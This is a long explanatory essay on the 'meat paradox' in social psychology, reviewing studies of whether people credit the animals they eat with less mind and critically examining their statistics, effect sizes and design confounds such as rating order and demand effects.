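# The meat paradox and the denial of minds to food animals

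## What is the meat paradox, and how do psychologists measure the mind people see in an animal?

The meat paradox is the conflict between caring about animals and eating them. Most people dislike the thought of hurting an animal, yet most people eat meat, which requires killing animals. Social psychologists study how people live with this conflict. One proposed answer, which has prompted much of the research, is that people see less mind in the animals they eat, including less capacity to feel pain or fear, to remember, and to understand what is happening to them.

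Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024, *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*) credit the name "meat paradox" to Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010, *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*). In the 2010 study, Loughnan and his colleagues gave people dried beef or dried nuts to eat and then asked them about a cow. They suggested that people escape the conflict by withdrawing moral concern from animals and denying that they can suffer.

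Surveys show that many people both care about animals and eat them, though advocacy groups run many of these surveys. The Vegan Society's *Are we still a nation of animal lovers?* (2026) found that 85% of British adults call themselves animal lovers, 65% find factory farming unacceptable and 82% eat meat, so at least 47% of the sample must both eat meat and object to factory farming. In a 2023 European Commission survey of 26,376 people across the European Union, 84% said their country should protect farmed animals better, as the pig-industry site 3tres3 (2023) reported. Few people act on these views by giving up meat. *How Many Adult Vegans Are in the U.S.?* (Mangels, Stahler and Wasserman, 2026) puts the share of American adults who never eat meat, fish, seafood or poultry at 5%. Its authors write for a vegetarian organisation, but Gallup, which has no stake in the matter, got a similar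 result in 2023, when 4% of Americans called themselves vegetarian, according to The Packer's *Gallup*.

None of this proves that meat eaters contradict themselves. Only 23% of the British sample found organic animal farming unacceptable, so many people seem to object to how animals live rather than to killing them. Someone who holds that view and buys accordingly is consistent, though most buyers can't be doing so if The Vegan Society is right that factory farms hold 85% of Britain's farmed animals. Psychologists use "paradox" loosely, to mean a tension that people may feel or may have found ways to avoid feeling.

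### Why mind matters

Philosophers from Jeremy Bentham to Peter Singer have tied moral standing, meaning how far a being's interests count for their own sake, to the capacity to suffer. On this view, killing a cow harms it less if it feels very little, so a meat eater who sees less mind in cows can find eating them less troubling.

Ordinary people seem to reason along similar lines. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, asked visitors to a website to compare 13 characters, among them a baby, a grown man, a dead woman, a family dog, a chimpanzee, a frog, a robot and God. Each survey took a single question, such as which of two characters is more able to feel pain, and ran it through all 78 possible pairs. From 2,399 completed surveys the researchers worked out which of 18 mental capacities rose and fell together from one character to the next. Two clusters came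 out:

- *Experience*, the capacity to feel, covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy.
- *Agency*, the capacity to think and act, covered self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought.

Respondents gave God a great deal of agency and little experience. Their judgments of which character it would be more painful to harm correlated strongly with experience (0.85, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none) and much less with agency (0.26). Judgments of which character more deserved punishment correlated weakly with experience (0.22) and strongly with agency (0.82). So a meat eater who wants to feel untroubled about eating beef has more to gain from doubting that a cow feels pain than from doubting that it can plan. The evidence for this is indirect because the list of characters included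 only three animals, none of which Americans commonly eat.

Weisman and colleagues later disputed the division of mind into experience and agency. In an abstract that Bownds (2017) reproduces, they report four studies in which people's ideas of mental life fell into three groups of capacities, those of the body, the heart and the mind. Each group mixes experience with agency. By then, the best-known experiments on meat had already used the two-part division.

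### Scoring a cow

Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012) reported those experiments in *Don't Mind Meat?*. They asked Australian students to rate how far an animal possesses each mental capacity on a list, from 1 ("definitely does not possess") to 7 ("definitely does possess"). The average of a person's ratings is the mind attribution score for that animal. The list changed between studies.

| What people rated | Capacities on the list |
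|---|---|
| 32 kinds of animal, from gorilla to housefly | 10: hunger, fear, pleasure, pain, rage, self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning |
| A cow and a sheep, one of them bound for slaughter | 15: seeing, hearing, tasting, hunger, pain, pleasure, fear, rage, joy, happiness, pride, desires, wishes, goals, planning |
| A cow and a sheep, one before and one after people learned what food they would sample | 18: seeing, hearing, tasting, hunger, pain, pleasure, fear, rage, joy, happiness, desiring, wishing, planning, choosing, thinking, intending, imagining, reasoning |

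An invented respondent, Anna, rates a cow on the ten-item list. On the five experience items, she gives it 7 for hunger, 6 for fear, 5 for pleasure, 7 for pain and 3 for rage, an average of 5.6. On the five agency items, she gives it 2 for self-control, 1 for morality, 5 for memory, 4 for emotion recognition and 2 for planning, an average of 2.8. The ten ratings add up to 42, so her overall score for the cow is 4.2, which doesn't show that she rated it higher on experience than on agency.

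Suppose Anna rates the cow again and takes one point off pain and one off fear. Her average score drops to 4.0. It would also drop to 4.0 if she instead took one point each off memory and planning. Only a change in pain and fear has much to do with the reluctance to harm that Gray and colleagues measured, but the average doesn't show which ratings changed.

Bastian and colleagues used one average because ratings of all ten capacities tended to go together for each of the 32 animals. A student who credited a cow with more pain than other students did would usually credit it with more planning as well. However, this common factor explained between 29% and 48% of the variation, leaving more than half unexplained. The longer lists also include capacities that hardly anyone doubts, such as a cow's ability to see and hear. Ratings of these items have little room to change, so they dilute any change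 in the rest. If every respondent lowered "pain" by three points and changed nothing else, the 15-item average would fall by 0.2. Experimenters have found shifts of about that size with cows and sheep, so a small shift in the average could in principle come from a large change on one important item or a slight change on all of them.

### Cognitive dissonance

The usual explanation for why people's opinions of a cow shift is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with each other or with one's behaviour. Leon Festinger, who set out the theory in 1957, held that people are motivated to reduce this discomfort. For example, a man who thinks flying is bad for the climate feels uneasy after booking a weekend in Rome. He could decide that the climate matters less to him than he thought, or he could cancel the trip. He could also tell himself that the plane would have flown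 anyway, which lets him keep both his belief and his plans.

In *A Structured Literature Review of the Meat Paradox*, Gradidge, Zawisza and colleagues (2021) describe three ways people can respond to the conflict between caring about animals and eating them: change their values, change their behaviour, or obscure the link between the two. Since most people still say they care about animals and still eat them, the reviewers infer that obscuring the link must be common. Seeing less mind in a cow would be one way to do it, because a person can then believe both that hurting animals is wrong and that producing a steak hurts the cow very little. Psychologists disagree about which version of dissonance theory fits the evidence, and whether some other process fits it better.

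### Reading the numbers

Most of the evidence is reported using two kinds of statistic. One is the correlation, written *r*, which measures how closely two quantities go together. It runs from –1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. It doesn't show which causes which, and its meaning depends on what the researcher is comparing. Jacobs and colleagues, who repeated two of the 2012 studies with 959 American meat eaters, correlated mind ratings with willingness to eat the animal. Across the 32 *animals* the correlation was –0.45, meaning that the kinds of animal people were readier to eat got lower average ratings. Across the *people* it was –0.06, meaning that those readier to eat animals in general gave ratings barely lower than anyone else's. The –0.45 figure therefore doesn't describe a difference between keen and reluctant meat eaters.

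Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical score lies from the average. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

Researchers can choose between different standard deviations to divide by, and the choice tends to follow the design of the experiment. An experimenter can ask each person to rate two animals, such as a cow that will graze and a sheep that will go to slaughter. Someone who rates generously does so for both animals, so this habit cancels out and a small shift can be detected with fairly few people. But the order can affect the ratings, because people may get stricter or more bored by the second animal, or notice that they are expected to compare the two. Alternatively, the experimenter can split people at random into two groups and compare the average ratings. Nobody sees the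 other condition, but differences in how people use the scale remain as noise, so the experiment needs more people.

When Jacobs and colleagues had each person rate two animals, the grazing animal averaged 4.81 and the one bound for slaughter 4.66, a gap of 0.15 points. They report a *d* of 0.30, which is the gap divided by the spread in people's individual differences between the two ratings, about half a point. Dividing by the spread of the ratings themselves, about one point, gives a *d* of 0.15. Both are valid, but the 0.30 reflects how consistently people shifted, while the 0.15 reflects how far they shifted compared with the ordinary disagreement between people. If two separate groups differed by a *d* of 0.15, a random member of the higher group would outscore a random member of the lower one about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

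### Three claims that need separate evidence

Writers on the meat paradox often treat three claims as one: that people attribute less mind to food animals than to other animals, that reminding people they eat an animal leads them to see less mind in it, and that seeing less mind in it serves to ease their discomfort. The first claim could be true without the second, and the second without the third. A food animal is one of a kind that the people in question raise or kill to eat, so in Australia a cow is a food animal and a dog is not.

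A correlation across species is enough to support the claim about food animals, but that correlation could exist without any self-deception. People might prefer to eat animals that really do have simpler minds. They might also see more mind in dogs than in pigs because they live with dogs and know more about them.

Testing the claim about reminders requires an experiment that presents the same kinds of animal with different descriptions. Even a clear drop in the ratings would not establish its cause. Bastian and colleagues consider the possibility that mentioning slaughter and packaging just leads people to think of the animal as a body to be used, without any discomfort. They reject this explanation based on their own later experiment, but it is a reasonable worry.

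To show that lower ratings ease discomfort, researchers have to measure the discomfort, and few have done so. Gradidge and colleagues reviewed 73 articles and judged that 70 supported the dissonance account. Only five of the 70 did so by measuring dissonance directly, for instance as reported discomfort or bad mood. The other 65 counted because their results were compatible with the theory, which is a much easier test to pass. Researchers' favourite term, *mind denial* or dementalization, tends to hide this gap. It means crediting an animal with less mind *because* doing so suits one's use of it, and a rating alone cannot establish that motive.

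A low rating is not in itself an error. Bastian and colleagues grant that animal minds are less complex than human ones, and someone who gives a cow 2 out of 7 for planning may well be right. Researchers have no known correct rating to compare answers with, but they can change something that has no bearing on the animal's mind and see whether the ratings change. A cow on its way to the abattoir has the same memory and capacity for pain as a cow on its way to the next paddock, so if people rate the two differently, something other than evidence about cows has influenced them. The experiment still can't show which rating is closer to the truth, because the thought of slaughter may have lowered one or a picture of a lamb on green grass may have raised the other.

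## Do people credit the animals they eat with less mind than other animals?

On average, people credit the animals they eat with less mind than other animals, at least among the animals that researchers have most often asked about. Bastian and colleagues recruited 71 first-year psychology students for a study of how people perceive animals' mental states, without mentioning meat, and later excluded the eight vegetarians. Each student rated 32 animals on ten mental capacities. The students also said whether they would choose to eat each animal and whether they would eat it if asked. The researchers combined these two answers into an "edibility" score, which measures willingness to eat an animal, whether or not anyone farms it. Finally, the students rated how bad they would feel if they ate the animal and how morally wrong it would be.

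Animals that got higher ratings for mind got lower ratings for edibility, with a correlation of –0.42. Mind went much more closely with feeling bad about eating the animal (0.77) and with judging it wrong (0.80). In the replication by Jacobs and colleagues, with 959 Americans, these last two came out at 0.80 and 0.83, alongside the –0.45 for edibility. (Their abstract swaps the original 0.77 and 0.80, but the body of the paper has them the right way round.)

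The mind-denial theory depends on the two strong correlations, because if people felt no worse about eating an animal with a rich mind, they would gain nothing by doubting that it had one. But the same correlations would appear if people judged every animal's mind accurately and felt guilty in proportion. Only the weaker correlation, with edibility, bears on whether people see less mind in the animals they eat.

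### Thirty-two animals, not 959 people

Jacobs and colleagues gave each person only 8 of the 32 animals, so about 240 people rated each one. They then averaged the ratings for each animal and correlated the 32 pairs of averages. Adding people makes each average more precise, but the correlation still rests on only 32 data points. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data, was therefore hardly narrower in the replication (–0.69 to –0.12) than in the original study (–0.67 to –0.08), even though the replication had fifteen times as many people. The original paper gives a *p*-value below 0.001 for its correlation of –0.42, meaning that chance alone would produce so strong a correlation less than once in a thousand times. With 32 animals, the *p*-value should be about 0.02.

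The replication used the same list of animals with two substitutions. It is good evidence that Americans in 2022 ranked these animals much as Australian students had a decade earlier, but it provides very little evidence about other animals.

A correlation across animals can also be strong even when there is none across people. In this invented example, three people rate three animals from 1 to 7. The first number in each cell is how much mind the person sees in the animal, and the second is how willing they are to eat it.

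| | Dog | Pig | Prawn | Person's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 5 / 1 | 3 / 5 | 1 / 6 | 3 / 4 |
| Carla | 6 / 1 | 4 / 3 | 2 / 5 | 4 / 3 |
| Dan | 7 / 1 | 5 / 4 | 3 / 7 | 5 / 4 |
| Animal's average | 6 / 1 | 4 / 4 | 2 / 6 | |

Mind and willingness to eat correlate at –0.99 across the three animals (bottom row), but at exactly 0 across the three people (last column). Dan rates every animal two points higher on mind than Ben does, but is equally willing to eat them overall.

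Even the replication's correlation of –0.06 across people probably overstates the link, because each person rated a random 8 of the 32 animals. Someone given the gorilla and the dog would tend to report more mind and less willingness to eat than someone given the prawn and the chicken, whatever their own attitudes. The published figures allow a rough estimate of this effect. Across animals, the covariance of the two ratings (their correlation times their standard deviations) is –0.45 × 0.76 × 1.66, or –0.57. Averaging over a random 8 animals out of 32 multiplies that by 1/8 × (1 – 8/32), which gives –0.053. Dividing by the standard deviations of people's averages, 1.00 and 1.18, gives a correlation of about –0.045. The random selection of animals could therefore account for most of the –0.06.

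Chance can't account for the other two correlations across people, 0.25 for feeling bad and 0.24 for moral wrongness, because it contributes only about 0.05 to each. Meat eaters who see more mind in animals seem to feel somewhat worse about eating them, but differ little in what they say they would eat. Excluding vegetarians presumably weakens the link, since it removes the people most likely to have acted on such feelings.

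Mind denial is about how a person regards particular animals, so none of this is evidence against it. Ben, Carla and Dan each see less mind in the animals they would rather eat, but their overall averages don't show this.

### Which animals are on the list

*Animal Images Database* (Possidónio, Graça and colleagues, 2019) seemed to contradict the result. In that study, 509 Portuguese volunteers each rated 12 photographs from a set showing 120 animals. Ratings of how edible an animal's meat was had almost no correlation with ratings of its capacity to feel (–0.05) or to think (–0.07).

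Possidónio and colleagues suggested that there was little room for a correlation because people rated 70% of their animals as hardly edible. But average edibility was similar in the two studies, at 2.99 in the Portuguese one and 2.80 in the American one, though the questions differed. Jacobs and colleagues suggested that the set contained too many mammals and birds, but 23 of the 32 animals on the original list were also mammals or birds. Neither explanation is very convincing. A simpler one is that the Portuguese correlations compare 509 people, so the comparable figure is –0.06, not –0.45, and the two studies agree.

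Jacobs and colleagues are still right that the choice of animals matters. Possidónio and colleagues also published average ratings for each of 12 classes of animal, which make a rough comparison across animals possible:

| Class | Edible | Can feel | Can think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bivalves (clams, mussels) | 4.38 | 2.85 | 2.17 |
| Fish | 4.20 | 4.41 | 3.46 |
| Cephalopods (squid) | 4.19 | 4.49 | 3.78 |
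| Crustaceans (lobster, shrimp) | 4.12 | 3.98 | 3.07 |
| Gastropods (snails) | 3.66 | 3.60 | 2.66 |
| Birds | 3.10 | 5.26 | 4.37 |
| Mammals | 2.71 | 5.83 | 5.26 |
| Reptiles | 2.21 | 4.86 | 4.16 |
| Arachnids | 1.93 | 3.89 | 3.10 |
| Amphibians | 1.85 | 4.17 | 3.08 |
| Insects | 1.82 | 3.85 | 2.95 |
| Earthworms and leeches | 1.61 | 3.28 | 2.52 |

Edibility and the capacity to feel correlate at about –0.07 across all 12 classes, and at about –0.7 without the bottom four. The second figure isn't a valid estimate, because it comes from dropping classes that didn't fit the pattern after seeing the data, but it shows how much the correlation can depend on which animals are listed. Bastian and colleagues' list included only two animals from those four classes, a frog and a housefly.

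Florian Lange raised this problem in his peer review of the replication (published with Chambers, 2024, *Confirmatory evidence that the denial of animal minds explains the "meat paradox"*). He asked whether 30 invertebrates would have given the same result. The Portuguese averages suggest not, since the correlation across the seven invertebrate classes is about 0.05. People see little mind in either clams or earthworms, but they eat only the clams. Presumably they find earthworms disgusting, although disgust isn't entirely separate from perceived mind. Ruby and Heine (2012) found that people felt more disgust at eating animals they thought intelligent.

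### Pigs and dogs

Even when a list of animals produces the correlation, people may be right that a prawn or a snail has a simpler mind than a dog. Much of the variation in ratings follows the type of animal. In *Diet Predicts Mind and Moral Concern*, Hankins, Jenkins and colleagues (2024) asked 41 British students to place photographs of animals along a scale from 0 to 100, once for agency and once for experience, and added the two positions. Chimpanzees, dogs, cows, pigs and horses averaged 140 out of 200, while tuna, dogfish, spiders and flies averaged 53.

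A fairer test compares food animals with similar animals that the same people don't eat. The British students rated a pig, a cow, a tuna and a chicken, with a dog, a horse, a dogfish and a peacock for comparison. The food animals scored 12 points lower, a real gap but a small one compared with the 87 points between close and distant relatives of humans. Matching animals by eye can't guarantee that a pig has as much mind as a dog, so even these 12 points might reflect a true difference between the animals' minds.

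If the facts about pigs and dogs explain the gap, vegetarians should see it too. Bilewicz, Imhoff and Drogosz (2011), in *The humanity of what we eat*, asked 177 vegetarians and vegans and 148 omnivores to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely an animal was to experience each of 12 emotions. Six were "primary" emotions that people readily attribute to animals, such as pain and fear. The other six were "secondary" emotions that people tend to reserve for humans: shame, hope, melancholy, love, guilt and tenderness. Each person rated either dogs or pigs, so nobody could deliberately rate the two alike.

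Omnivores rated dogs 3.66 and pigs 2.73 for secondary emotions, a gap of 0.93. Vegetarians rated dogs 4.13 and pigs 3.93, a gap of 0.20 that could easily be due to chance. Omnivores also scored higher on social dominance orientation, a person's acceptance of some groups ranking above others, but adjusting for it did not remove the difference.

This result is better evidence of mind denial than a correlation across species, because omnivores and vegetarians judged the same two animals. It is less clear that omnivores deny pigs pain and fear, which have most to do with people's reluctance to harm an animal. Omnivores also rated pigs low on primary emotions, but the pattern was weaker. In an earlier study of 123 people by the same team, omnivores were more likely than vegetarians to call guilt and nostalgia uniquely human, but the groups didn't differ on fear and panic.

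Hankins and colleagues did not find the same pattern. Their 19 vegetarians and vegans gave higher ratings overall than the 22 omnivores, but rated food animals below the matched animals by about as much. Taken at face value, this counts against mind denial, since people who don't eat pigs have no need to think less of them. But the sample is too small to provide strong evidence, and 11 of the 19 had given up meat for reasons other than animal welfare. Bilewicz and colleagues had eight times as many participants, but they advertised on vegetarian message boards, so their vegetarians were probably unusually committed.

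### Which came first?

Even if the gap between omnivores and vegetarians is real, it could arise without anyone lowering their opinion of pigs. If ten meat eaters rate a pig's emotional life, five giving it 4 and five giving it 2, their average is 3. If three of those who gave it 4 then become vegetarian because of what they believe about pigs, the seven remaining meat eaters average about 2.6 and the three vegetarians average 4, though no one has changed their rating. The correlation across species could likewise arise because people decline to eat animals they already think are clever.

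Bilewicz and colleagues favour moral disengagement, ways of thinking that let people do harm without condemning themselves, as the explanation. They accept that eating meat could plausibly shape beliefs about animal minds, that those beliefs could shape diet, and that both could happen at once. *Beliefs about animal emotions are associated with self-reported consumer behaviors* instead treats beliefs about what animals feel as a possible cause of avoiding animal products.

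If giving up meat removes a motive for denying minds, vegetarians should differ from omnivores mainly in how much mind they credit to pigs, cows and chickens. Hankins and colleagues found that the groups differed over animals in general, and took this as tentative support for the view that beliefs about animal minds come before the decision to avoid meat. The Portuguese data fit that reading. Most of the 120 animals were ones that people would hardly consider eating, yet the 35 people who avoided meat rated animals' capacity to feel at 5.63, compared with 4.72 for omnivores.

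This evidence is weak, though, because someone who stops eating pigs and comes to think better of them might then think better of animals generally. In Bilewicz and colleagues' data, the difference between the groups was much larger for pigs (*d* = 1.30) than for dogs (*d* = 0.57), as we would expect if the motive were tied to eating. Selection could also produce this pattern if the people who quit are mainly those who think a pig is much like a dog.

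Hankins and colleagues suggest following people as they start or stop a vegetarian diet, and comparing those who do so for different reasons. If people who gave up meat on medical advice then began to see more mind in pigs, their earlier beliefs about pigs would be a poor explanation for the link between diet and seeing minds in animals.

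## Does being told that an animal will be eaten lower the mind people see in it?

Comparing omnivores with vegetarians can't show whether the diet or the belief came first. An experiment avoids this problem because the researcher decides what each person learns about an animal. In most of the experiments on cows, sheep and pigs, people rated an animal's mind about 0.2 points lower on a seven-point scale when told it was going to slaughter. The effect was much larger in a small experiment on an animal the participants had probably never thought about.

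### The tree kangaroo

Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011), in *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing*, recruited 80 Americans online for a study of "Distant Nations" and told them about Bennett's tree kangaroo. Everyone read that the animal lives only in Papua New Guinea, where none of them had been, and that its population is large and steady. Each person then got one of four versions of the rest:

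| Version | People | How the animal dies | Do local people eat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 21 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Accidental death | 19 | Storms knock it out of trees | Not mentioned |
| Collected meat | 19 | Storms knock it out of trees | Yes, they collect the bodies |
| Hunted meat | 21 | People hunt it | Yes |

The two meat versions also described traditional cooking methods that keep the meat tender and tasty. Participants completed five sentences, including one that began "The tree kangaroo is", then rated, on a scale from 1 to 10, how much the animal would suffer if harmed and how much it deserved moral treatment.

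People thought the tree kangaroo was less able to suffer if they read either meat version rather than the plain "animal" version (*p* < 0.01 for each). Their judgments barely differed between the accidental-death and plain versions (*p* = 0.76), or between the hunting and collecting versions (*p* = 0.84). The judgments seem to have depended on whether people eat the animal, not on whether it dies or people kill it.

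The paper shows the average ratings only in a graph, but it gives a standardised coefficient of –0.403 for the two meat versions against the other two, which works out at a *d* of about 0.88. With a difference that large, a random person from the non-meat groups would give a higher rating than a random person from the meat groups about 73 times in 100. (One printed statistic must be wrong. The paper pairs an *F* of 17.74 with a *p* of 0.003, whereas an *F* of about 5 would fit both that *p* and the coefficient.)

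The evidence for an effect on moral concern is weaker. People who read about meat thought the animal somewhat less deserving of moral treatment, but chance could explain the difference (*p* = 0.097). Bratanova and colleagues argue that calling an animal food lowers moral concern indirectly, by lowering its perceived capacity to suffer, and their statistical model is consistent with this. But each person gave both ratings in the same session, so the model can't show whether perceiving less capacity to suffer reduced people's concern or the reverse.

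The researchers chose a distant country to rule out cognitive dissonance, since an American who reads about dinner in Papua New Guinea hasn't chosen or harmed anything and so has little to feel uneasy about. They propose instead that the label "food" draws attention to taste and tenderness and away from suffering. The sentences people completed support the first part of this explanation, because they mentioned food-related features 1.65 times on average after a meat version and 0.03 times after the others. Completing the sentences may also have strengthened the effect, since someone who has just written that the tree kangaroo is tasty then has to say how much it can suffer.

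### Reminding people about cows and sheep

In the second study of their 2012 paper, Bastian and colleagues reminded 66 meat-eating Australian students of something they already knew, that people eat cows and sheep. The students saw photographs of a cow and a sheep, both surrounded by grass. They first read that one animal "will be moved to other paddocks", where it would mostly eat grass with others of its kind, and rated it on 15 mental capacities. After about five minutes on an unrelated task, they read that the other animal "will be taken to an abattoir, killed, butchered" and sold in supermarkets, and rated it too. Some students read that the cow was going to the abattoir and others that the sheep was, so a general belief that cows are cleverer than sheep would roughly cancel out.

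The grazing animal averaged 4.30 and the one bound for the abattoir 4.08, and chance would rarely produce such a gap (*p* = 0.002).

When Jacobs and colleagues repeated the experiment with 959 Americans, the average mind rating was 4.81 for the grazing animal and 4.66 for the one bound for slaughter. Peer reviewers had approved the method and analysis before the team collected any data, which left little room to choose an analysis that suited the result. The drop of 0.15 is smaller than in the original experiment but estimated far more precisely, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.12 to 0.18. Individual ratings moved in both directions. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 62% of people rated the slaughter-bound animal lower than the grazing one, and 38% rated it higher.

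The replication also matters because Brock Bastian, an author of all the other experiments in this section, took no part in conducting it, though he did review it.

### Pictures of slaughter

Tan, Bastian and Smillie (2024), in *Meating of the Minds*, used a harsher reminder. In their first study, 311 American omnivores chose a meat dish to cook in the coming week, knowing that two of them would have the ingredients paid for. Each person saw a picture and description of a cow or pig in a field and another of a cow or pig going through slaughter, with the order varied between people. They rated the animal on 18 capacities after each picture and answered personality questionnaires in between. Ratings averaged 4.84 for the animal in the field and 4.64 for the one at slaughter.

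Their second study separated the effect of words from the effect of pictures. All 232 participants first rated cows or pigs after seeing one in a field. Later, 117 of them saw the slaughter picture and its description, and their ratings fell from 4.94 to 4.76. The other 115 saw the peaceful picture again, this time with text saying that the animal was about to be slaughtered for meat. Their ratings barely changed, from 5.01 to 4.97.

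Tan and colleagues suggest that a reminder may have to be vivid to work, which may be true, but their data don't establish it. The drop was 0.14 points larger after the picture than after text alone, with a confidence interval from roughly –0.05 to 0.33 (*p* = 0.15), so the two reminders may have worked equally well. Following their registered plan, the researchers then combined the two groups and found a drop from 4.98 to 4.86.

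### How large is the effect?

Jacobs and colleagues give a *d* of 0.40 for the original study. That figure and the replication's 0.30 both divide the drop in ratings by the spread of people's individual changes. Tan and colleagues' figures match a division by the spread of the ratings themselves, so their 0.15 isn't directly comparable with the replication's 0.30. The table gives both versions.

| Experiment | People | No mention of food or slaughter | Food or slaughter | Drop in points (95% interval) | *d*, by spread of ratings | *d*, by spread of changes |
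|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree kangaroo, separate groups, 2011 | 80 | Graph only | Graph only | Graph only | 0.88 | Not applicable |
| Cow and sheep, text, 2012 | 66 | 4.30 | 4.08 | 0.22 (0.08 to 0.36) | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Cow and lamb, text, replication | 959 | 4.81 | 4.66 | 0.15 (0.12 to 0.18) | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Cow or pig, slaughter picture, order varied | 311 | 4.84 | 4.64 | 0.20 (0.07 to 0.33) | 0.15 | 0.18 |
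| Cow or pig, slaughter picture, field first | 117 | 4.94 | 4.76 | 0.18 (0.01 to 0.35) | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Cow or pig, text only, field first | 115 | 5.01 | 4.97 | 0.04 (–0.04 to 0.12) | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The intervals, and the values of *d* missing from the papers, are calculated from the published averages, standard deviations and *t*-values, so their last digit is approximate.

The last column shows a much stronger effect in the replication than in Tan and colleagues' first study (0.30 against 0.18), but in scale points the replication's effect was slightly weaker. This is because individual changes varied by about half a point in the replication and by more than a full point in Tan and colleagues' study. People in the replication rated the two animals almost back to back, while Tan and colleagues' participants filled in several questionnaires between ratings, which probably made their answers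 less consistent. The effects in the replication and both slaughter-picture results are all about 0.15 when measured against the spread of ratings.

The text-only result is harder to reconcile with the other studies. Bastian and colleagues and Jacobs and colleagues also used only text and a peaceful photograph, yet their ratings fell by 0.22 and 0.15. Tan and colleagues' text-only interval ends at about 0.12, where the replication's begins, so chance does not explain the gap very well. The gap may be because Tan and colleagues changed the question for their second study and asked about "cows" or "pigs" in general instead of "this animal". Learning one cow's fate may do little to change people's view of cows. The long break between ratings could also have weakened the contrast between the two descriptions. Tan and colleagues mention another null result, by Kunst and Hohle in 2016, and suggest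 that such differences in design may explain why some studies find no effect.

In all five comparisons, people also disagreed more about the animal going to slaughter. The standard deviation rose from 1.14 to 1.44 in Tan and colleagues' first study, and by smaller amounts in the other four comparisons. This would happen if some people cut their ratings sharply while others kept them the same or raised them. Tan and colleagues looked for personality traits that might distinguish these groups, but found different traits in each study.

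The small sample probably explains part of why the effect was so much larger for the tree kangaroo. With 40 people in each group, only a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations or more counts as statistically significant, so studies of this size that report an effect tend to overestimate it. But the confidence interval for the 0.88 runs from about 0.4 to 1.3, and even its lower end is well above 0.15.

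The studies also used different measures. Bratanova and colleagues asked directly about suffering, while the cow studies averaged pain with at least 14 other capacities. I think it matters more that participants had to be told that the tree kangaroo was food.

Students already know that a cow in a paddock is a food animal. If being food lowers the mind people see in cows, it has also lowered the rating of the grazing cow, and the experiment measures only the additional effect of a reminder.

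### The grazing animal came first

In both the 2012 study and the replication, all participants rated the grazing animal before the one bound for slaughter. If people give the second animal lower ratings just because it comes second, the result would look like mind denial. Varying which species comes first does not prevent this.

Jacobs and colleagues found that it made no difference whether people saw the cow or the lamb first, or whether they did this experiment before or after rating eight animals from the longer list. But they never varied whether the harmless description came first, so they couldn't test whether that order mattered. In his review of the finished replication, published with Chambers, Florian Lange made the general point that a faithful replication shares the original study's limitations.

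Bastian and colleagues also gave the questionnaire to 57 vegetarian students, whose average rating was 5.06 for the grazing animal and 5.07 for the one they were told would be eaten. If answering the questions twice were enough to lower the ratings, the vegetarians' ratings should have fallen too. This comparison is only a partial safeguard, because the vegetarians were four years older on average than the other group and filled in the form near a vegetarian restaurant, and some may have made a point of treating both animals alike. The difference between the two groups' changes in rating is also only about twice its standard error, which is modest evidence. Urban, Beran and colleagues (2022), in *Don't mind meat (replication of Study 2 from Bastian et al., 2012)*, planned a further replication to test whether the effect is stronger in people who eat meat.

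Tan and colleagues' first study addresses the order problem. Suppose that people always rate the second animal 0.2 points lower and that slaughter has no effect. People who see the field first would then rate the slaughtered animal 0.2 points lower, and people who see the slaughter first would rate it 0.2 points higher. With equal numbers in each order, the average gap would be zero. Tan and colleagues found a gap of 0.20 and no sign that order mattered, so order alone can't explain their result. Order could still have added to the drops in the other studies, but those drops were about the same size.

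### Guessing the purpose

Everyone in the cow, sheep and pig experiments saw both a peaceful description and a slaughter description and answered the same questions after each. Many could have guessed that the researchers were interested in the difference, and varying the order of the descriptions doesn't prevent this.

The replication probably made this easier. After rating the grazing animal, participants had to identify its fate, and one of the three possible answers was that it had been butchered for meat. The next animal they saw was on its way to be butchered. Ben De Groeve warned about this question before the study began, in a review published with Chambers (2022), *Does denial of animal minds explain the "meat paradox"?* In their *Reply to decision letter reviews* (2022), the replication team agreed to put the question after the mind ratings and to let people continue even if they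 got it wrong. This only partly solves the problem, because participants still answered the question about the grazing animal before rating the slaughter-bound one. The team also enlarged, bolded and underlined the captions so that nobody would miss them.

Some people who guessed correctly might lower the second rating to oblige the researchers, while others might keep the two equal so as not to look biased. When the team dropped the five-minute task between the animals, Lange had noted that people might answer more consistently without it or might exaggerate the contrast. Jacobs and colleagues discuss only the first possibility. They argue that rating the animals back to back makes any inconsistency easier to notice, so finding an effect anyway suggests either that the motive is strong or that the break doesn't matter. But if people exaggerated the contrast, dropping the break would have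 made the effect easier to find.

Showing each person only one description would largely remove the problem. Bratanova and colleagues did this with the tree kangaroo, which is the main reason to take their small experiment seriously. Doing it with cows would take many more people, about 700 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.15. Comparing only the first ratings in Tan and colleagues' first study would leave about 155 people in each group, and only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect that small.

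### Killing or eating?

People who read the abattoir text learn that the animal will die violently and that someone will eat it, and either fact could lower their ratings of its mind. Bratanova and colleagues cite earlier work in which people attributed less mind to humans who were suffering, so perhaps people see less mind in any victim, whether or not it will be eaten.

Tan and colleagues' first study can't settle this, because its slaughter picture added violence to the other possible causes. Their second study comes closer, since both groups learned that the animal would become meat but only one saw the killing. A reliably larger drop in perceived mind in that group would have suggested that the violence contributed, but the difference between the groups was too uncertain to show this.

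The second study helps with a smaller worry about the first, which asked people to rate "this animal" while they looked at one being slaughtered. Someone who took the question literally might reasonably give that animal a low score for joy or planning. The second study asked about cows or pigs in general, and the drop after the slaughter picture was almost the same, at 0.18 points.

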